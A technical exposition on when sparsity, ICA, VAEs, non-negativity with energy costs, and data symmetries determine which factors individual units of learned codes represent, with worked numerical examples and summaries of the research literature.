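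With two Gaussians of equal variance, L1 has no effect on the angle. The cloud of data points is round, so every rotation is a symmetry of the data. No other penalty on the code could recover the sources for the same reason.

With two uniform sources, L1 favours the wrong code. The data fill a square whose sides are parallel to the source axes. The corners are the points furthest from the centre, and for a given Euclidean length, a code's L1 norm is lowest on an axis. Rotating the square by 45 degrees puts the corners on the axes and lowers the average L1 norm by about 6%. The resulting code is unique apart from order and signs, but both units respond to both sources, and more data would not correct this error.

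### Independent component analysis

These examples are instances of an older problem, which Hyvärinen and Oja (2000) introduce in *Independent Component Analysis* with two people speaking in a room with two microphones. Each microphone records a different mixture of the voices, so the recordings are x = As, where the mixing matrix A and the sources s are both unknown. Independent component analysis (ICA) unmixes the recordings so that the results are as statistically independent as possible.

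Many ICA algorithms begin by whitening the data, which means removing correlations and rescaling so that the variance is the same in every direction. The algorithm then has only a rotation or reflection left to find, and the principal directions of the whitened data give no information about which one.

The search for the angle relies on the central limit theorem, by which a sum of independent variables is usually closer to a Gaussian than the variables themselves are. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore look for the combinations that are least Gaussian. One measure is kurtosis, which for a variable y with a mean of zero and a variance of one is

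average of y⁴ − 3

Excess kurtosis is 0 for a Gaussian. It is −1.2 for a uniform variable, which has no extreme values, and 3 for a Laplace variable, which is usually near zero and occasionally large. An equally weighted sum of two independent uniform or two independent Laplace variables has half the excess kurtosis of each variable, −0.6 or 1.5, so in both cases the sources are farther from 0 than their sum.

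Multiple Gaussian sources can't be told apart from their mixtures, because the mixtures are also Gaussian. *Measure Transformed Independent Component Analysis* (2013) states that, when there are as many sources as inputs, the data determine A up to the order and scale of its columns if and only if at most one source is Gaussian. One Gaussian source is allowed because there is no second one to mix it with.

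ICA can use the absolute value of the kurtosis to recover both uniform and Laplace sources. Minimising the L1 norm recovers Laplace sources but mixes uniform ones. For two independent Laplace variables of scale one, the average L1 norm is 2 when they are aligned with the axes and 2.12 when they are rotated by 45 degrees. Recovering uniform sources would require maximising the L1 norm instead. *On the Link Between L1-PCA and ICA* (2017) proves that a version of PCA that maximises this norm can perform ICA on whitened data.

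L1 and ICA can also identify different sources. If the two sources in the first row of the table are active equally often, the data consist of four equally likely points, (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Hyvärinen and Oja use these points as an example of variables that are uncorrelated but not independent, since one variable must be zero whenever the other is not. Rotating the points by 45 degrees gives (±0.71, ±0.71), with all four combinations of signs equally likely, so the two new coordinates are independent.

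ICA would choose the coin flips, and L1 chooses the code with one active unit. Both accounts produce identical data, so we can't tell from the data which one describes how they arose. L1 gives the correct answer only if the true factors are sparse, and training does not test that assumption.

ReLU units add a restriction of their own, because rotating a non-negative code usually makes some of its entries negative.

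### Rotations in a variational autoencoder

The VAE described earlier has the same rotational ambiguity, even though its encoder and decoder are nonlinear. If we rotate the distribution that the encoder produces for each input and have the decoder first undo the rotation, the reconstructions stay the same. The KL penalty also stays the same, because the standard normal distribution is rotationally symmetric.

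Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018) prove the result for the usual VAE objective in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*. *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) extends it to the β-VAE, which multiplies the KL term by a constant β. In tests on images of simple shapes, raising β did not make individual units correspond better to individual factors.

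In practice, though, VAEs often align their units with recognisable factors, such as the angle of a face. Rolínek and colleagues traced this to the requirement that the encoder add independent noise to each unit, which programmers probably adopted for convenience. Rotating independent noise of unequal sizes makes it correlated, and the encoder can't produce correlated noise, so the rotation is no longer a symmetry.

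The effect on the decoder follows from its Jacobian J, the table of how much each output changes when each activation changes slightly. Column Jᵢ lists the effects of unit i. Noise with standard deviation σᵢ in that unit adds about σᵢ²‖Jᵢ‖² to the squared error, while the KL charge contains −½ log σᵢ². Choosing the best σᵢ for every unit leaves a cost of

log(‖J₁‖ · ‖J₂‖ · … · ‖Jₖ‖)

plus a constant. Rotating the code does not change the volume of the box that the columns span, and for a given volume the product of their lengths is smallest when they are perpendicular. For example, the columns (2, 0) and (0, 1) have a product of 2. After a rotation by 45 degrees, both columns have a length of 1.58, and the product is 2.5.

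But if the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 1), they stay perpendicular and of length 1 at every angle, so the product is always 1. Like PCA, VAEs cannot separate two factors whose effects on the output are equally strong.

### An L1 penalty on the decoder's effects

Rhodes and Lee (2021), in *Local Disentanglement in Variational Auto-Encoders Using Jacobian $L_1$ Regularization*, tried to close this gap by adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of all the entries of J:

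γ · Σ |Jₚᵢ|

where p runs over the pixels, i over the units, and γ sets the strength. For the columns (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum is 2. After a rotation by 45 degrees, all four entries have an absolute value of 0.71, and the sum is 2.83. The penalty thus breaks the tie.

An L1 penalty on the decoder's Jacobian favors units that each change few pixels, rather than inputs that activate few units. In a linear autoencoder the Jacobian is the dictionary, so the penalty would apply to the weights of the atoms. It can therefore separate two Gaussian sources that each drive one pixel, which no penalty on activations can do, because rotating the units' directions changes the Jacobian's L1 norm even though the distribution of pixel values is rotationally symmetric. The penalty assumes that each source drives few pixels. If each Gaussian source in fact drove both pixels, the penalty would still align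 the units with single pixels.

Rhodes and Lee tested the method on images of three identical black dots on a white background. The dots' positions give six factors, and because the dots look alike, moving any one of them changes the image by the same amount. In a β-VAE with ten units, each unit tended to move several dots at once. With the L1 penalty, the main units at a given image each moved mostly one dot. On patches of Olshausen and Field's natural photographs, the penalty produced small, localised patterns, while the β-VAE's patterns spread over the whole patch.

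The improvement was only local. Rhodes and Lee used standard metrics to score how well units matched factors, on images whose factors all lay within a chosen distance of a random starting point. When that distance was 1% of the full range, the penalised models scored significantly higher than the β-VAEs, but over the full range the two were statistically indistinguishable. At 10%, the penalised models also beat five other VAE variants. The advantage over the β-VAEs did not extend to the full range because a unit can follow one dot in some images and a different dot in others, and a penalty on small changes around each image does not prevent this.

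The method was also slow, taking about two and a half hours per model instead of 45 minutes, because it needs an extra pass through the decoder for every unit. A large γ could make training collapse. Rhodes and Lee expected little benefit for images of a single robot arm, where the main factors all move the same object and so change the same pixels.

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) later provided theoretical support. Factors have a sparsity gap if the true Jacobian has fewer non-zero entries when its columns follow the factors than when they mix them in any way. The paper proves that if both the true and learned factors have this gap, each learned factor corresponds locally to one true factor. The theorem doesn't require the factors to be independent or their distributions to have a particular shape, so it covers Gaussians. For one-dimensional factors, the gap is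 guaranteed if each factor shares less than half of its pixels with the others.

They present this as the justification for Rhodes and Lee's results, but their theorem uses an L0 criterion, the number of non-zero entries, and L1 can favor a different solution. Suppose one factor has the effects (4, 1, 1, 0, 0) on five pixels and another has (4, 0, 0, 1, 1). The factors share only one of the three pixels each affects. The aligned columns have 6 non-zero entries. Rotating them by 45 degrees raises this to 9 but lowers the L1 norm from 12 to 11.3, because the rotation cancels the large shared effect in one column. The L1 penalty would therefore mix factors that the theorem would identify.

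Matthes and colleagues also prove that local alignment extends to the whole dataset under certain conditions, one of which is that different small changes in the factors always produce different images. Rhodes and Lee's dots violate this condition because they are identical and may overlap. When two dots coincide, moving one slightly gives the same picture as moving the other in the same way. The theory therefore does not predict the global alignment that Rhodes and Lee did not find.

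The L0 criterion is too hard to optimise directly. Matthes and colleagues tried a substitute that penalises pixels affected by more than one factor, on artificial data with two, three or five groups of factors. It worked well when the groups shared few outputs, but training got stuck in poor solutions more often as the overlap grew.

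## Non-negative activity and energy cost: when units separate the factors

An L1 penalty can align units with the wrong directions, as it does for uniform sources. Another constraint is non-negativity: neurons cannot fire at a negative rate, and a ReLU prevents artificial units from having negative activity. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) argued in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints* that non-negativity and an energy cost together make each unit respond to a single factor behind the data, such as an animal's position or its distance from an object. Later work identified the exact conditions under which this is true, which are narrower than the original paper stated.

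### Why a mixed unit needs a larger bias

Suppose that two independent factors, s₁ and s₂, each have a mean of zero and range from −a to a. A unit that mixes them might compute

z = 0.8s₁ − 0.6s₂ + b

The weighted sum is lowest, at −1.4a, when s₁ is −a and s₂ is a. This combination occurs because the factors are independent, so the bias b must be at least 1.4a to keep the activity from going negative. If one unit instead has a weight of 0.8 on s₁ and another has a weight of −0.6 on s₂, they need biases of only 0.8a and 0.6a.

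The energy cost is the average squared activity, which equals the variance of the activity plus the square of its mean. The total variance is the same for the mixed unit as for the separate pair. Each unit's mean is its bias, so the squared-mean term is 1.96a² for the mixed unit and 0.64a² + 0.36a² = 1.00a² for the pair.

For a whole code z = Ms + b with the smallest possible biases, the average squared activity is

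(σ² + a²) · Σ Mⱼₖ² + a² · Σ |Mⱼₖ||Mⱼₗ|

where σ² is the variance of each factor. The right-hand sum runs over all units j and all pairs of different factors k and l. It is zero only if no unit has a non-zero weight on more than one factor. Rotating the code leaves the left-hand sum as it was but usually changes the right-hand one. Non-negativity can therefore break the rotational symmetry that a squared L2 penalty leaves in place.

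### The theorem and its correction

In the main theorem, the network does not receive the factors themselves. Its input is x = As, where the columns of A are perpendicular and equally long. The factors are independent, with the same variance and the same symmetric range. The theorem compares all codes that meet four conditions:

- The code is a linear function of the factors plus a bias.
- No activation is ever negative.
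- A linear decoder with weights W reconstructs the input exactly.
- The sum of the squares of the entries of W, called the read-out norm here, has a fixed value K.

Among these codes, the ones with the lowest average squared activity all separate the factors, meaning each unit responds to at most one factor and each factor has at least one unit. A factor may have several units, since four copies at half the activity, each with half the read-out weight, have the same total squared activity as one unit.

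The version published in 2023 lacked the first condition and required only a finite read-out norm. This leaves the scaling loophole open, so no code has the lowest energy. Jacob Zavatone-Veth found the error in the proof, and Whittington and colleagues have since added the missing conditions and a counterexample that shows why the first one matters.

The counterexample has two factors, both uniform between −1 and 1, and four units:

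ReLU(u), ReLU(−u), ReLU(v), ReLU(−v)

with u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Subtracting the second unit from the first gives u, subtracting the fourth from the third gives v, and the decoder can recover both factors from these. Every unit responds to both factors. With a read-out norm of 4, the average squared activity is 2/3, while the best linear code needs 4/3. The rectified units do better because they need no bias. No other non-negative code with this read-out norm uses less energy.

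Four units that rectify s₁ and s₂ separately use exactly as much energy as the four mixed units. Only one unit in each pair is active at a time, so the total squared activity of the mixed code is u² + v², which equals s₁² + s₂² and would be the same for any other rotation of the factors. Pairs of rectified units therefore restore the rotational symmetry that non-negativity broke in the linear case. A ReLU autoencoder can learn such pairs, so the theorem does not guarantee that it will separate the factors. For nonlinear codes, the evidence comes from experiments.

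### Removing one constraint at a time

In the simplest experiment, Whittington and colleagues drew 200,000 samples of six independent, uniform factors and mixed them with a random rotation to make six inputs. A network with one hidden layer of 188 linear units learned to predict six targets, each a random linear combination of the inputs. The training loss penalised negative activations, squared activations and squared weights.

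They scored each unit by what share of its information about the factors concerned the factor it encoded most strongly. With all three penalties, the hidden layer split into separate groups of units, one for each factor, but removing any one penalty made the units mix factors. Autoencoders with ten units, trained on 50-dimensional mixtures of six factors, also needed all the constraints, whether they were linear or deep and nonlinear.

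In a ReLU network with five hidden layers, every layer separated the factors when the inputs were linear mixtures of them. When the experimenters cubed these inputs to make them nonlinear, only the later layers separated the factors. On Shapes3D, a set of artificial images with six known factors, adding a ReLU to the units of a β-VAE improved its separation scores.

A ReLU also makes a code sparser, so sparsity could have caused these results. To check, Whittington and colleagues repeated the experiment with six uniform factors using a sparsity penalty alone, at a range of strengths. The units did not separate the factors at any strength. A sparsity penalty on the weights did not separate them either.

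This is good evidence that non-negativity can separate factors that sparsity cannot. It is weaker evidence against sparsity in general, because L1 is expected to prefer a mixed code for uniform factors. Sparsity succeeds elsewhere in the same paper, where an autoencoder with ten units learned six categories that appeared one at a time. Both the biological constraints and an L1 penalty led each unit to respond to a single category.

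The theorem for categories is also more general than the one for factors, because a code for six categories is a list of six vectors and is therefore automatically linear in the six yes-or-no variables that indicate which category is present. For a given energy, the vectors are easiest to read out when they are perpendicular. Two non-negative vectors are perpendicular only if no unit is active in both, so each unit is active for only one category.

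### Range matters more than independence

The argument about biases used independence only to ensure that the factors' extreme values occur together. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, replaced independence with an exact condition on the data. They studied a linear autoencoder with non-negative activations, which receives the factors directly and reconstructs them perfectly. It minimises the average squared activity plus λ times the squared weights of the encoder and decoder.

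Subtract the mean from each factor, and reverse the sign of any factor whose lowest value is further from zero than its highest. The best code separates the factors if and only if every set of weights w that mixes them satisfies

(min w · s)² + Σ wⱼwₖ · mean(sⱼsₖ) > Σ (wⱼ · min sⱼ)²

The middle sum runs over j ≠ k, and each minimum is over the data. The first term is the squared bias that a mixed unit needs. The second is the energy that correlations between the factors add to or subtract from a mixed unit. The right-hand side is the sum of the squared biases of separate units. λ does not appear, so the strength of the weight penalty makes no difference here.

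The condition also has a geometric form. For two factors with lowest values −m₁ and −m₂ and covariance c, let F be the matrix with rows (m₁², −c) and (−c, m₂²). The points y that satisfy

yᵀF⁻¹y = 1

usually form an ellipse. The best code separates the factors if and only if this ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the data, the shape that a rubber band would take if stretched around all the data points. If the equation gives an unbounded curve instead of an ellipse, the best code is mixed.

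For two uncorrelated factors that range from −1 to 1, the ellipse is a circle of radius 1. If the data reach all four corners of the square, the circle fits inside their hull. Suppose that only one data point lies at the corner (−1, −1), and that s₁ + s₂ is at least −1.3 for all the others. Deleting that point cuts off the corner of the hull. The new edge passes 0.92 from the centre, so the circle no longer fits. For a unit with weights of 0.71 on both factors, the deletion lowers the required bias from 1.41 to 0.92. The square of the new bias is 0.85, while the squared biases of separate units still add up to 1.

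Dorrell and colleagues ran this kind of experiment on two datasets that differed by a single point. Every unit in the optimised code responded to only one factor when the point was included, but some units responded to both when it was left out. The team also generated many other datasets, and their condition correctly predicted which ones would give separated codes, while a standard measure of statistical dependence did not.

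The ellipse never extends further along a factor's axis than that factor's lowest value, so it always fits inside the full rectangle. Factors that reach every corner of their joint range therefore get separate units, however strongly they are correlated. Uncorrelated factors can still share a unit. The waves cos t and cos 2t are uncorrelated, but they never reach −1 at the same time, so a unit that adds them needs a bias of only 1.125. Its squared bias is 1.27, compared with a total of 2 for two separate units. Recurrent networks that had to produce two such waves mixed them when one frequency was a multiple of the other and separated them when the ratio was irrational.

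The condition can also favour the opposite code from L1. In the earlier example, exactly one of two sources is active at a time, at 1 or −1. The four data points form a diamond, and the circle of radius 1 extends outside it. The aligned code has an average squared activity of 3, and the code rotated by 45 degrees has 2. Non-negativity with a squared energy cost therefore favours the rotated code, whose units are the two independent coin flips that ICA would find, while L1 favours the aligned code, which has one active unit at a time. This conflict depends on the sources taking both signs. If they are independent, never negative and usually zero, the data include the corner where both are zero, and separate units are best under the energy cost too.

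### How much one data point matters in practice

Trained networks were less sensitive to individual data points than the exact condition, which can depend on a single one. In one task, a ReLU network with 25 hidden units saw an 81-pixel image with one pixel lit and had to report which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. Removing one corner combination of region and position from the training data did not cause units to respond to both factors, but removing more of that corner did. Duplicating images to correlate region and position did less harm, as long as every combination still occurred.

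Some of the theory's sensitivity comes from requiring perfect reconstruction. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset from the four corners of a square, one of which occurred only 1% of the time. When reconstruction errors were penalized heavily, the units separated the two factors. With a weaker penalty, the network reconstructed the rare corner poorly and its units mixed the factors.

They also applied the condition to recordings of grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves. In one experiment with rewards in fixed places, the grid patterns warped towards the rewards, so the cells mixed position with reward. In another, which alternated between fixed and random rewards, the cells encoded only position. Position and reward were correlated in both experiments, but every combination of them occurred only in the second. In simulated networks, units for position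 and reward stayed separate until every room had its rewards in fixed places. The recordings predate the theory, so they show that it can account for known results but do not test a prediction.

### When the factors' atoms overlap

The results so far assume that each factor affects the input in a direction perpendicular to the others. In *Convex Efficient Coding*, Dorrell and colleagues allowed any linear mixture x = As in which the columns of A, the true atoms, are linearly independent. The cost is the same as before, but the ellipse now depends on the atoms:

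F = λG(AᵀA)G − λ(AᵀA)⁻¹ − Σ

Σ is the covariance matrix of the factors. G is a diagonal matrix chosen so that the diagonal entries of F are again the squares of the factors' lowest values.

The factors are tightly scattered if the ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the centred factors and touches the hull's edge only in the directions that belong to single factors. If it touched the edge in any other direction, a unit could mix factors without increasing the energy cost. According to the theorem, the best code represents every factor, with at most one per unit, if and only if the factors are tightly scattered.

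The proof starts from the best separated code and adds a very weak unit with weights w. To leading order, this changes the total cost by

(min w · s)² − wᵀFw

If this is negative for some mixture, the separated code is not optimal. If it is positive for every mixture, no small change improves the code, and because the problem is convex in the similarities between codes, no large change does either.

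As an example, take two uncorrelated factors with a variance of 1/3 that range from −1 to 1, atoms of length one with dot product g, and λ = 0.1. The diagonal entries of F are then 1, and the other two are

g · (4/3 + 0.2/(1 − g²))

The table compares data that reach all four corners with the earlier data that lack the corner (−1, −1).

| Dot product of the atoms | All corners present | One corner missing |
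|---|---|---|
| −0.15 | separate | separate |
| 0 | separate | mixed |
| 0.65 | mixed | mixed |

When atoms point in similar directions, the weight penalty favours units that respond to both factors in the same way. In the bottom row, this outweighs the extra bias, even if the factors are fully independent. When atoms point in partly opposite directions, the weight penalty discourages such units. In the top row, this offsets the effect of the missing corner. Dorrell and colleagues found examples of both in simulations.

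Overlap can prevent separation even when the weight penalty is tiny. For two independent uniform factors, mixing has the lower cost at every value of λ once the dot product exceeds 0.75. This is a counterexample to the suggestion by Whittington and colleagues that a small enough weight penalty would favour separation for any mixture. Their assumption of perpendicular columns is still reasonable for a few factors with random effects on many inputs, since random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

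*Convex Efficient Coding* also covers autoencoders that reconstruct imperfectly, although part of the formula for F then requires a numerical search. In a simulated example, increasing the penalties turned a separated code into a mixed one. A more serious limit for language models is that the theorem does not apply to superposition, because it assumes linearly independent atoms, which cannot outnumber the input dimensions.

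### Codes with the same similarity matrix

The similarity matrix contains the dot products between the codes of each pair of inputs. Rotating all the codes together leaves the matrix unchanged, so in general it does not determine what individual units respond to. But a rotation may make some activations negative, and non-negativity rules those rotations out.

Suppose two units have the codes (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) for three inputs. Any rotation or reflection other than swapping the units makes an activation negative, so the similarity matrix of dot products determines both units, apart from their order. If the codes are instead (0, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), neither unit is ever active while the other is silent. Rotating these codes by 20 degrees gives (0, 0), (0.77, 0.81) and (0.13, 1.11), which are still non-negative and have the same dot products.

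For larger codes, Dorrell and colleagues proved a sufficient condition much like tight scattering. It uses an ellipse centred on the average code, with a matrix F whose diagonal entries are the squares of the units' average activations. If at least one such ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the codes and touches the hull only in the directions of single units, then every non-negative code with the same similarity matrix contains the same units in some order. They conjecture that the condition is also necessary. Sparse codes meet it more easily because their units are often silent while others are active.

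This result requires a known similarity matrix, so it is useful only if the training objective determines one. Many objectives with squared costs do, and Dorrell and colleagues use this to defend the study of single neurons. But the result implies only that the units are the same in every optimal code, not that they match the factors behind the data.

### L1 costs and factors with several dimensions

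The exact conditions all use squared activity. Dorrell and colleagues also considered a cost proportional to activity raised to a power p in their paper on range. For any p above 1, factors that reach every corner of their joint range still get separate units. At p = 1, which is the L1 cost, their argument guarantees only that splitting a mixed unit does not raise the cost. For example, the unit with weights 0.8 and −0.6 has an average activity of 1.4a, and the two units that replace it have average activities of 0.8a and 0.6a, which also add up to 1.4a.

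In this example, L1 does favour separation when the whole code is counted. A rotated code needs a second mixed unit, with weights 0.6 and 0.8, which brings the total average activity to 2.8a. Two units that each follow one factor with a weight of 1 have the same read-out norm but a total of only 2a. Unlike the squared cost, the L1 penalty increases when one factor is divided among several units.

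That comparison involves linear units with biases. With pairs of rectified units, as in the counterexample, the total activity is |u| + |v|. For uniform factors, the L1 penalty is then lower for the mixed code than for the separated one, and the squared penalty is the same for both. Non-negativity therefore doesn't prevent a ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty from mixing dense factors.

*Convex Efficient Coding* includes a modified L1 cost, which adds up each unit's activity over all inputs, squares the total, and sums over units. With this cost, training a one-layer ReLU autoencoder is a convex problem in the similarity matrix if there are at least as many units as data points. But the modified cost favours spreading activity across several units, as a squared L2 penalty does. The proof doesn't work with the usual L1 penalty because that penalty isn't a function of the similarity matrix.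 For example, the 20-degree rotation above kept every dot product but lowered the total L1 from 3 to 2.82. The theorem on tight scattering uses only the squared cost.

Some factors have more than one dimension, such as a position on a floor or an angle described by its sine and cosine. Dorrell and colleagues proved that separate groups of units are best for such factors if every value of one factor can occur with every value of the other, again for p above 1. They have no exact condition because their proof compares mixed codes with the best separated code, which is hard to find for a factor with several dimensions.

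*Convex Efficient Coding* gives a similar guarantee for groups of units. If two groups represent factors whose values can occur in every combination, an optimal code never mixes the groups, but the code within a group may still be free to rotate. Non-negativity and energy cost can therefore give an angle its own set of units without determining which angle each unit responds to most strongly.

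## Symmetries of the data: the ring that an L1 penalty cannot anchor

When every angle is equally common, as might be true of the direction an object faces, the units that represent the angle can start anywhere on the circle. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth worked out how this freedom affects a learned code. An L1 penalty can affect how many units cover the circle, but it doesn't determine their positions, and those positions change which inputs have similar codes.

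### Four units on a circle

The basic model has inputs on the unit circle, x = (cos ψ, sin ψ), and four ReLU units without biases. The encoder weights have length one and point in the directions φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°. A unit's activation is the cosine of the angle between the input and the unit's direction, or zero if that angle is more than 90°, so each unit responds to half of the circle. The offset φ is the gauge angle. Physicists use "gauge" for a quantity that they can set freely without changing anything measurable.

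The decoder uses the same four vectors as atoms. Units 1 and 3 point in opposite directions, and ReLU(p) − ReLU(−p) = p for any number p, so together they contribute (w₁ · x)w₁ to the output. Units 2 and 4 contribute (w₂ · x)w₂. Since w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular and have length one, these are the two components of x along a pair of axes, and they add up to x. The argument holds for every φ. At φ = 30°, for example, the input (1, 0) has the code (0.87, 0, 0, 0.5), which decodes to

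0.87 · (0.87, 0.5) + 0.5 · (0.5, −0.87) = (1, 0)

apart from rounding.

Four is the smallest number that works. With three evenly spaced units, only one would be active near the centre of each unit's range, and it would respond identically to inputs 10° to either side of that centre.

The reconstruction is perfect at every angle, but the codes differ.

| Gauge angle φ | Code for (1, 0) | Code for (0, 1) | Dot product |
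|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 30° | (0.87, 0, 0, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.87, 0, 0) | 0.43 |
| 45° | (0.71, 0, 0, 0.71) | (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) | 0.5 |

The dot product is sin φ cos φ. It rises from 0 to 0.5 at 45° and falls back to 0 at 90°, where the units are in their original positions with their labels permuted. For the four inputs (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), the similarity matrix has ones on the diagonal, sin φ cos φ for neighbouring inputs and zeros for opposite ones.

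Each of these inputs activates a single unit at φ = 0, where the code looks aligned with the axes, but activates two units equally at 45°, where the code looks mixed. Neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers often compare networks through their similarity matrices, because renaming the units or rotating the code leaves the matrix unchanged. One common score, centred kernel alignment (CKA), is 1 for identical matrices. It is 0.82 for the rings at 0° and 45°, although the two networks produce the same output for every input.

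### Why the similarities change

Equal weight decay determines a linear autoencoder's code only up to a rotation, which preserves every dot product. Turning the ring of units instead gives each input another input's previous code, and in general no single rotation of the four-dimensional code space can do that.

As the input travels once around its circle, the code follows four quarter-circles, each in the plane of two neighbouring units. The quarter-circles meet at corners, which the code reaches when the input points in the direction of a unit. Changing φ moves all the codes along this path, and the dot product of two codes stays constant only while both are on the same quarter-circle. For inputs 45° apart, the dot product is 0.71 when both codes lie on one quarter-circle and 0.85 when a corner lies midway between them.

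Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth proved that, in general, a data symmetry leaves the whole similarity matrix unchanged if and only if a single rotation or reflection of the code space maps every old code to its new one. Sliding along a track with corners does not meet this condition unless the slide is a multiple of 90°, which only renames the units.

Symmetries of the network can also change the similarity matrix when the hidden layer is nonlinear. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) showed that a large class of these symmetries amounts to adding, duplicating and rescaling hidden units. Together, these operations can make the similarity matrices nearly uncorrelated between two networks that compute exactly the same function. Theiss and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions, choosing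 the network with the smallest weights removes this ambiguity.

By their criterion, four-unit rings at different angles φ are equivalent networks, since they all output x. Preferring small weights can't single out one of these rings, because rotating the encoder weights and the atoms together changes neither their lengths nor the output. The penalty on activations is therefore the only term in the objective that might depend on φ.

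### The average penalty is flat

For n evenly spaced units, the L1 norm of the code for an input at angle ψ is

S(φ − ψ) = Σ ReLU(cos(2πk/n + φ − ψ))

where k runs from 0 to n − 1. If φ increases by 2π/n, every unit moves into the place of the next one and the sum stays the same, so S repeats every 2π/n. When the inputs are spread evenly over the circle, averaging over ψ covers exactly n of these periods. Changing φ changes only the point in the period at which the averaging starts, so the average does not depend on φ.

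With four units, S is 1 for an input that points along a unit and 1.41 for an input midway between two units. Turning the ring lowers S for some inputs and raises it for others, but the average is always 4/π, or about 1.27.

The same proof works if the penalty sums any power of the activations. It also works if the inputs vary in length, because a ReLU unit without a bias responds in proportion to the input's length. This is a case of the earlier principle about transformations that leave both the data and the whole objective unchanged.

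When n is a multiple of four, the squared activations add up to n/4 for every input, so a squared L2 penalty is the same at every φ however the inputs are distributed. The L1 norm varies from input to input, so unevenly distributed inputs could make an L1 penalty lower at some values of φ than at others.

Only some kinds of unevenness in the data make the average L1 norm depend on φ. Suppose inputs near 0° are more common than inputs near 180°, with a density proportional to 1 + ½ cos ψ. The four-unit sum S has the same value at ψ, ψ + 90°, ψ + 180° and ψ + 270°, and the densities at those four angles always add up to the same total. The average therefore stays at 1.27 for every φ, although the data no longer have rotational symmetry. With a density proportional to 1 + cos 4ψ, which has peaks 90° apart, the average ranges from 1.19 when the units point at the peaks to 1.36 when they point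 between them.

The exact condition that Dorrell and colleagues derived for non-negative codes with a squared energy cost agrees with this result. We can treat cos ψ and sin ψ as two factors with perpendicular effects on the input. They are uncorrelated and each has a minimum of −1, so the ellipse in the condition is a circle of radius one. The convex hull of the data is the disc inside that circle. The ellipse therefore touches the edge of the hull in every direction, whereas tight scattering requires it to touch only in the directions of single factors. As a result, no pair of axes is better than any other.

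### Silent units at different angles

These results concern units that are already evenly spaced. To see what training produces, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth trained ReLU autoencoders with 15 hidden units on two-dimensional Gaussian data with equal variance in every direction. They used weight decay with a coefficient of 0.1, an L1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 and batches of 100 inputs. All but four units became inactive. The remaining four were about 90° apart, but the three runs shown in the paper ended at different angles and had different similarity matrices. When they removed the L1 penalty and kept the other settings, the weights of the 15 units did not collapse into four directions.

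A short calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests why the penalty silences units. Assume that the encoder weights and the atoms are the same vectors, as weight decay encourages, and that n units are evenly spaced, with n even. Perfect reconstruction then requires each vector to have length 2/√n. The squared lengths of the encoder weights add up to 4 for any n, so weight decay does not favour a particular number of units. The average L1 norm is

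n · (2/√n)/π = 2√n/π

which is 1.27 for 4 units and 2.55 for 16. Among these solutions, the L1 penalty is lowest for the smallest ring that can reconstruct the circle, and that ring has four units.

The calculation assumes that the atoms can have any length. If their length is fixed at one, the encoder weights must have length 4/n, and the average L1 norm is 4/π for every even n ≥ 4. Weighting each activation by the length of its atom gives the same result. Both are standard ways to stop an autoencoder from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its atoms. With either one, a ring of 16 units has the same average penalty as a ring of 4.

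Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on circles with the weighted L1 penalty. When every input had length one, the loss kept falling slightly as they added units and levelled off only after dozens. The extra units divided the circle into shorter arcs, which can lower the penalty. When atoms have length one, the L1 norm of a perfect code is at least the length of the input, here 1. A ring of half-circle units averages 1.27, and many units with narrow arcs can come closer to 1.

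When the inputs instead varied in length from 0.5 to 2, the gains stopped at about two units per dimension, or four on a circle. Michaud and colleagues think the SAEs had learned a set of axes, with one unit for each direction along each axis. Narrow arcs probably stop helping because a ReLU unit needs a bias to ignore nearby directions, and a bias that gives the right arc for short inputs gives the wrong one for long inputs. The inputs in the 15-unit experiment also varied in length, so the two studies' results match at four units where their data are comparable.

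Noise in training can reduce the effective number of units without any L1 penalty. When Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth updated the weights after each input, which makes the updates noisy, the weight vectors of 15 units clustered along four perpendicular directions. The surplus units became copies of one another instead of becoming inactive, and the similarity matrix again depended on the angle of the whole group of vectors.

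### Stimuli at fixed steps

Real datasets have finitely many inputs, so a perfectly even circle is an idealisation. If N inputs are evenly spaced, only turns by multiples of 360°/N are symmetries of the data, and the L1 penalty can vary between those turns. The appendix to the ring paper works through the case of four inputs and four units, where the average L1 norm is cos φ + sin φ for φ between 0° and 90°. Extending the calculation to N inputs, where N is a multiple of four, gives the following values.

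| Evenly spaced inputs | Lowest average L1 | Highest average L1 | Arrangements with the lowest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 1.414 | 1 |
| 8 | 1.207 | 1.307 | 2 |
| 180 | 1.2731 | 1.2733 | 45 |

The last column counts arrangements that differ by more than the names of the units.

With four inputs, the penalty is 1 when each unit points at an input and 1.414 when each unit points midway between two inputs. L1 therefore selects one arrangement, up to renaming, and the similarity matrix for that arrangement is zero off the diagonal.

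With eight inputs, the lowest value occurs at both 0° and 45°. In both arrangements, the four units point at alternate inputs. The arrangements are equally sparse on average, but the similarity between the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) is 0 at 0° and 0.5 at 45°. Two training runs could therefore both reach the minimum but produce different similarities for these inputs.

Adding inputs increases the number of equally good arrangements and shrinks the difference between good and bad ones. With 180 inputs, the L1 penalty at the worst angle is only 0.015% higher than at the best. A difference that small is unlikely to affect training, so a circle sampled every two degrees behaves much like a continuous one.

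### One character at 180 angles

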